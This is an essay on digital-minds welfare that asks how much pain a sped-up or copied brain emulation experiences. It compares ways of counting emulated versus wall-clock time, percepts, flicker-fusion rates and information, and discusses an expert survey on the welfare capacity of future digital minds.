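If an emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed has a toothache for one wall-clock hour, a subjectivist who counts emulated time will count it as 1,000 ordinary hours, or about 42 days, while an objectivist who counts wall-clock time will count it as one.

Mogensen's explanation in terms of gaps in consciousness allows slightly more. If percepts and the gaps between them are equally long, then $1 + y/x = 2$, so a higher frame rate can at most double the pain, to two ordinary hours. But this cap assumes that percepts keep their length, and a uniform speed change alters it. If percepts and gaps both last 100 ms at $k = 1$, a living person has 18,000 percepts in an hour and the woman has 18 million, each lasting 0.1 ms, so her total pain is still one ordinary hour. To reach two hours, the percepts would have to stay 100 ms long while the gaps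 closed up, and only 36,000 would fit, which is one in 500 of the percepts in her 42 days.

Suppose the engineers instead run 1,000 copies of her for the same hour at $k = 1$, each on its own machine in its own identical kitchen. Objectivists and subjectivists both count 1,000 ordinary hours, provided that identical copies have separate experiences. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that they do. He rejects Unification, the view that two brains in the same state share a single experience, for two reasons. It implies that there is no moral objection to copying a brain in severe pain. It also implies that if the universe is infinite, nobody could ever cause any new pain, because chance has probably produced every possible human brain state somewhere already.

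| Way of counting | One emulation at $k = 1000$ | 1,000 copies at $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Emulated time | 1,000 ordinary hours | 1,000 |
| Wall-clock time | 1 | 1,000 |
| Percepts of fixed length, with gaps as long as the percepts | at most 2 | 1,000 |
| Emulated time, with identical experiences counted once | 1,000 | 1 |

The last row assumes that the fast emulation's thoughts change over the 42 days, so that no two of her hours are exactly alike.

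Two situations with the same total need not be equally bad. Many people would think it worse for one person to have a toothache for 42 days than for a thousand people to have one for an hour each. A subjectivist who thinks so should prefer the copies, but an objectivist should prefer the fast emulation, because on that view she has only one hour of toothache and nobody else has any.

The objectivist's figure for the copies also depends on the hardware. A machine fast enough to run one emulation at $k = 1000$ could run all 1,000 copies at $k = 1$ by updating each in turn. In an hour, it would work on each copy for a total of 3.6 seconds and leave it idle the rest of the time. An objectivist who leaves out idle time would count $1{,}000 \times 3.6$ seconds, or one hour, the same as for the fast emulation. If the copies ran on 1,000 slower machines that were busy throughout, the same objectivist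 would count 1,000 hours.

### Wall-clock time multiplied by speed

The simplest unit for a subjectivist comes from Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of claims that they put forward "very tentatively". They suggest that the quantity of experience can vary in several ways, including the number of copies, the number of times a subject repeats an experience, and its duration, which they define as wall-clock time multiplied by the speed of computation. They add that two runs of a program produce twice as much experience as one, and that running a computation in half the time produces the same amount. If we multiply these factors together, $N$ copies that each go through $R$ runs of length $T$ at speed $k$ have

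$$Q = N \times R \times T \times k$$

ordinary hours of pain. The fast emulation gives $1 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1000$ and the copies give $1000 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1$. The engineers could also replay a single emulated hour 1,000 times at $k = 1000$, taking 3.6 seconds each time, which gives $1 \times 1000 \times 0.001 \times 1000$. The total is 1,000 in every case.

Bostrom and Shulman state this formula without arguing for it, and it won't persuade an objectivist because it assumes the answer to their dispute. It also works only if "speed of computation" means $k$ and not the number of operations the machine performs per second. An emulation that modelled individual molecules would need vastly more operations per emulated second than one that modelled whole neurons, but the song wouldn't last any longer for the emulated woman.

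### Frames and flicker

Counting experiential frames seems to require no reference speed, since a frame is part of the mind itself. But researchers disagree about how long a frame lasts. An ordinary hour contains 8,000 frames if each lasts 450 ms, like the longest windows in the experiment with cancelling offsets. It contains about 36,000 if each lasts one cycle of the alpha rhythm, a brain wave of 8 to 12 cycles per second. Mogensen cites evidence that slower alpha rhythms make perception coarser in time. In one experiment, speeding up or slowing down people's alpha rhythms with electrical stimulation changed how long they judged a stimulus to last.

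The choice of frame doesn't matter for the fast emulation. She has 8 million frames of one kind or 36 million of the other, and both are 1,000 times the ordinary number. The choice does matter when we compare different kinds of mind. If an animal's alpha rhythm were twice as fast as ours but its windows for combining lines were the same length as ours, an hour of its pain would equal two ordinary hours if we counted alpha cycles and one if we counted windows. If a mind's experience were continuous, it would have no frames to count.

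Animal welfare researchers have looked for something easier to measure. One candidate is the *critical flicker-fusion frequency*, the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady. Mogensen gives figures of about 60 flickers per second for humans, 146 for the pied flycatcher, a small bird, and 200 to 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. If subjective time were proportional to this frequency, an hour of pain would amount to about 2.4 human hours for the flycatcher and could amount to almost six for a fly. In *The subjective experience of time*, a summary of his work for the research organization Rethink Priorities, Schukraft estimates a roughly 70% chance that there are morally relevant differences in subjective time between species. He argues that an animal's rate of experience determines how many subjective moments of pain it has during a painful event of a given length.

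The flicker test gives the expected result for a closed emulation. At $k = 1000$ the woman can see a lamp in her simulated kitchen flicker at up to 60 cycles per second by her clock, which is 60,000 by the laboratory's. But if she watched a real lamp through a camera that took 60 pictures a second, the camera couldn't show her flicker faster than 30 cycles per second. She would do worse on the test than a living person, although her brain ran a thousand times faster.

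The result also depends on the visual task. Humans can detect flicker at about 60 cycles per second, but the volunteers with the wrist-worn display could read its digits only up to about 21. These two measures differ by a factor of almost three, nearly as large as the gap between humans and the slowest insects. It is also unclear why the speed of an animal's vision should indicate how fast it experiences pain. On Phillips's theory, in which time seems slow because thoughts race, an animal could have faster vision than ours without experiencing more subjective time.

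### Four kinds of information

Another proposal is to count the information that passes through a mind. Lee distinguishes four things this could mean and doubts that all of them are well defined. The last column of the table applies his definitions to the fast emulation's toothache.

| Meaning of "information" | What it counts | The toothache at $k = 1000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Improbability | How unlikely the experienced scene was beforehand | Very little after the first moments, because a steady ache is predictable |
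| Size | How many yes-or-no questions it would take to establish what the person perceives | 1,000 times as much as in an ordinary hour |
| Resolution | How fine a difference in time or space the person can perceive | Unchanged by the emulated clock, 1,000 times finer in time by the laboratory's, but not a quantity that adds up over the hour |
| Temporal cues | How many events the brain can use to estimate duration | 1,000 times as many as in an ordinary hour |

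On the first meaning, a surprising minute could contain more subjective time than 42 days of toothache, which can't be right. The second and fourth meanings give the subjectivist's number. But Lee's objection to treating information as felt duration applies to all four, since a mind that never registered the flow of information would have no sense of duration. A creature might also time everything with a dedicated internal oscillator and ignore how much information it processed. So the flow of information is neither sufficient nor necessary for a sense of duration. Measures designed for perception may also not apply to a mind that has only thoughts, mental images and pains.

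All this is compatible with using information to measure how much pain there is, rather than how long it feels, but it would be a strange measure. A toothache endured while watching a film comes with more information than one endured in a dark room, yet the film, if anything, makes the pain easier to bear. Lee does allow that information is an interesting measure of how much experience a person has, and that it is reasonable to want rich experiences.

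### A fixed budget at different speeds

Writers who expect digital minds to matter greatly often assume speeds far above 1,000 times human speed. Hanson's figure in *Scales* is a million times human speed or more, which depends on cheap energy and cooling. That is at least 65 million times faster than the human-scale simulation that Lu and colleagues ran. Hanson's estimate of the energy limit is optimistic. In an outline of *The Age of Em*, he expects emulations on "reversible" hardware, designed to waste very little energy, to use much less energy than human brains at the same speed.

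Hanson also argues that the cost of running an emulation is nearly proportional to its speed, because a brain's work divides easily among many processors. The outline of *The Age of Em* suggests that this probably holds from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. If so, an operator with a fixed budget chooses between a few fast emulations and many slow ones. The table shows what the price of one emulation at $k = 1{,}000{,}000$ would buy, assuming every emulation has the same steady toothache.

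| Emulations | Speed of each | Ordinary hours per laboratory hour, by emulated time | By wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 million |
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1 billion |
| 1 trillion | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 1 trillion |

A subjectivist counts a million ordinary hours of pain, or about 114 years, whatever the operator does. For an objectivist, the total varies by a factor of a trillion. If the emulations were happy instead, an objectivist who wanted to maximize happiness would run as many as possible, as slowly as possible. The cost of memory would set a limit, because even a very slow emulation has to store its state. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* reports Hanson's estimates for the slowest emulations, which range from a millionth to a hundred-trillionth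 of human speed, with a middle figure of a ten-billionth. At that middle speed, an emulation that had been running since the beginning of the universe would have lived for about a year, and a single step of 0.1 ms would take more than 11 days of laboratory time. The state might sit unchanged in memory for most of those days, and it is hard to believe that the emulation would be happy during that time.

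These totals bear on Shulman and Bostrom's argument in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that some digital minds could have superhumanly strong claims to resources. Speed is one of several reasons they give, and Mogensen objects that this reason assumes that felt duration is what matters. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, criticizes them for conflating the claim that one digital mind could outweigh a human being with the claim that a large number of them could do so collectively.

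If objectivism is right and wall-clock time is what counts, a fast emulation's speed gives her no stronger claim than anyone else's. But if Hanson is right about costs, the money needed to run one emulation at $k = 1{,}000{,}000$ could instead run about a million at $k = 1$, and together they would have as much welfare as subjectivists attribute to the fast one. So even if Mogensen is right, digital minds could account for most of the welfare in the future.

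### What a survey of experts counted

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people, including researchers on digital minds and AI, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and considered only those whose welfare capacity (their capacity to be benefited or harmed) was at least roughly that of a typical human. Participants had to assume that the first such mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and then estimate how long it would take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of various numbers of humans.

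| Humans matched | Median estimate | Mean, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 497.6 years |

The means are much longer because a few participants expected growth to take centuries or more. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

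The "Speed" section of their report, which contains these forecasts, concerns how fast the population's welfare capacity grows, not how fast each mind runs. The question didn't tell participants whether to take clock speed into account. In their comments, they noted that a digital mind could have many more experiences than a human in the same objective time, but also that this would add nothing if welfare depends on objective duration. The forecast of a billion humans' worth of welfare could therefore mean a billion minds at human speed or a million at $k = 1000$, and we can't tell which from the median.

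"Welfare capacity" is also ambiguous. Some participants noticed that the question could be about a single moment or a total over time. At any given moment the fast emulation's toothache hurts no more than a living person's, so by a momentary measure she has the capacity of one human. Over an hour, a subjectivist gives her the capacity of 1,000. Either measure is usable, but mixing them would count speed twice. Someone who multiplied her weight by 1,000 because she is fast, and then added up her pain over 1,000 emulated hours, would get a million ordinary hours of pain.

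Caviola and Saad mentioned fast hardware when they asked about digital minds with more than 1,000 times a human's welfare capacity. For a subjectivist, an emulation running slightly faster than $k = 1000$ would qualify through speed alone. The median participant expected minds above that threshold to account for 7.5% of all digital welfare ten years after the first digital mind, and the most common answer was zero. Reasons for low estimates included technical barriers and the lack of a commercial motive to build such minds. Most participants therefore seem to have imagined many fairly ordinary minds rather than a few extremely fast ones.

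### Minds with no original to compare

The speed factor $k$ compares an emulation with the brain it copies, so it doesn't apply to a machine-learning system, which copies no brain. Participants in the survey thought the first digital mind would most likely be a machine-learning system. If such a system has experiences, we can still compare two runs of the same program. By Bostrom and Shulman's rule, a run at double speed contains the same experience in half the time. But we can't infer from this how an hour of either run compares with an hour of human life.

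To compare very different minds, Mogensen prefers to start with people. He suggests finding the psychological quantities that change when time seems to drag or fly for one person, such as the pace of thought, and then comparing their normal values in different kinds of mind. This could work for a hummingbird or an emulation. But he worries that the more two minds differ, the less sense it makes to ask which does more thinking. He compares the question to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

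For systems that copy no brain, we could measure subjective time by the amount of computing they do. Caviola and Saad report, among other considerations, the assumption that a digital mind needs about as much computing as a human brain, which they put at around $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations per second. A trillion such minds would need $10^{27}$. The survey used this assumption to estimate how many minds the available computers could run, not how much time passes for each. But we could extend it to subjective time. A system in pain that performed $10^{18}$ operations per second for an hour would then have 1,000 ordinary hours of pain, whether it was one fast mind or a thousand slower ones.

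The yardstick rests only on the assumption that machines and brains need similar amounts of computing to produce similar minds, and differences in efficiency make it unreliable. The same passage cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing AI developers need for the same work to a third each year. If a programmer rewrote a suffering system to have the same thoughts and feelings with a third of the arithmetic, its pain would fall by two thirds according to this measure. Adding pointless calculations could also triple the measured pain. For an emulation, we could correct such errors by timing the original brain with an ordinary clock, but we can't do this for a system that has no original.

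Objectivists can time the system with an ordinary clock, so they don't need a reference speed, but they do need to know how many minds there are. Suppose a language model has experiences, and a company runs it in 1,000 conversations at once for an hour. If each conversation involves a separate mind, that hour contains 1,000 hours of experience by the wall clock. If all the conversations belong to one mind, it contains one hour. Caviola and Saad considered giving their participants a rule for deciding where one digital mind ends and another begins, but left it out, partly because they struggled to find a suitable one.
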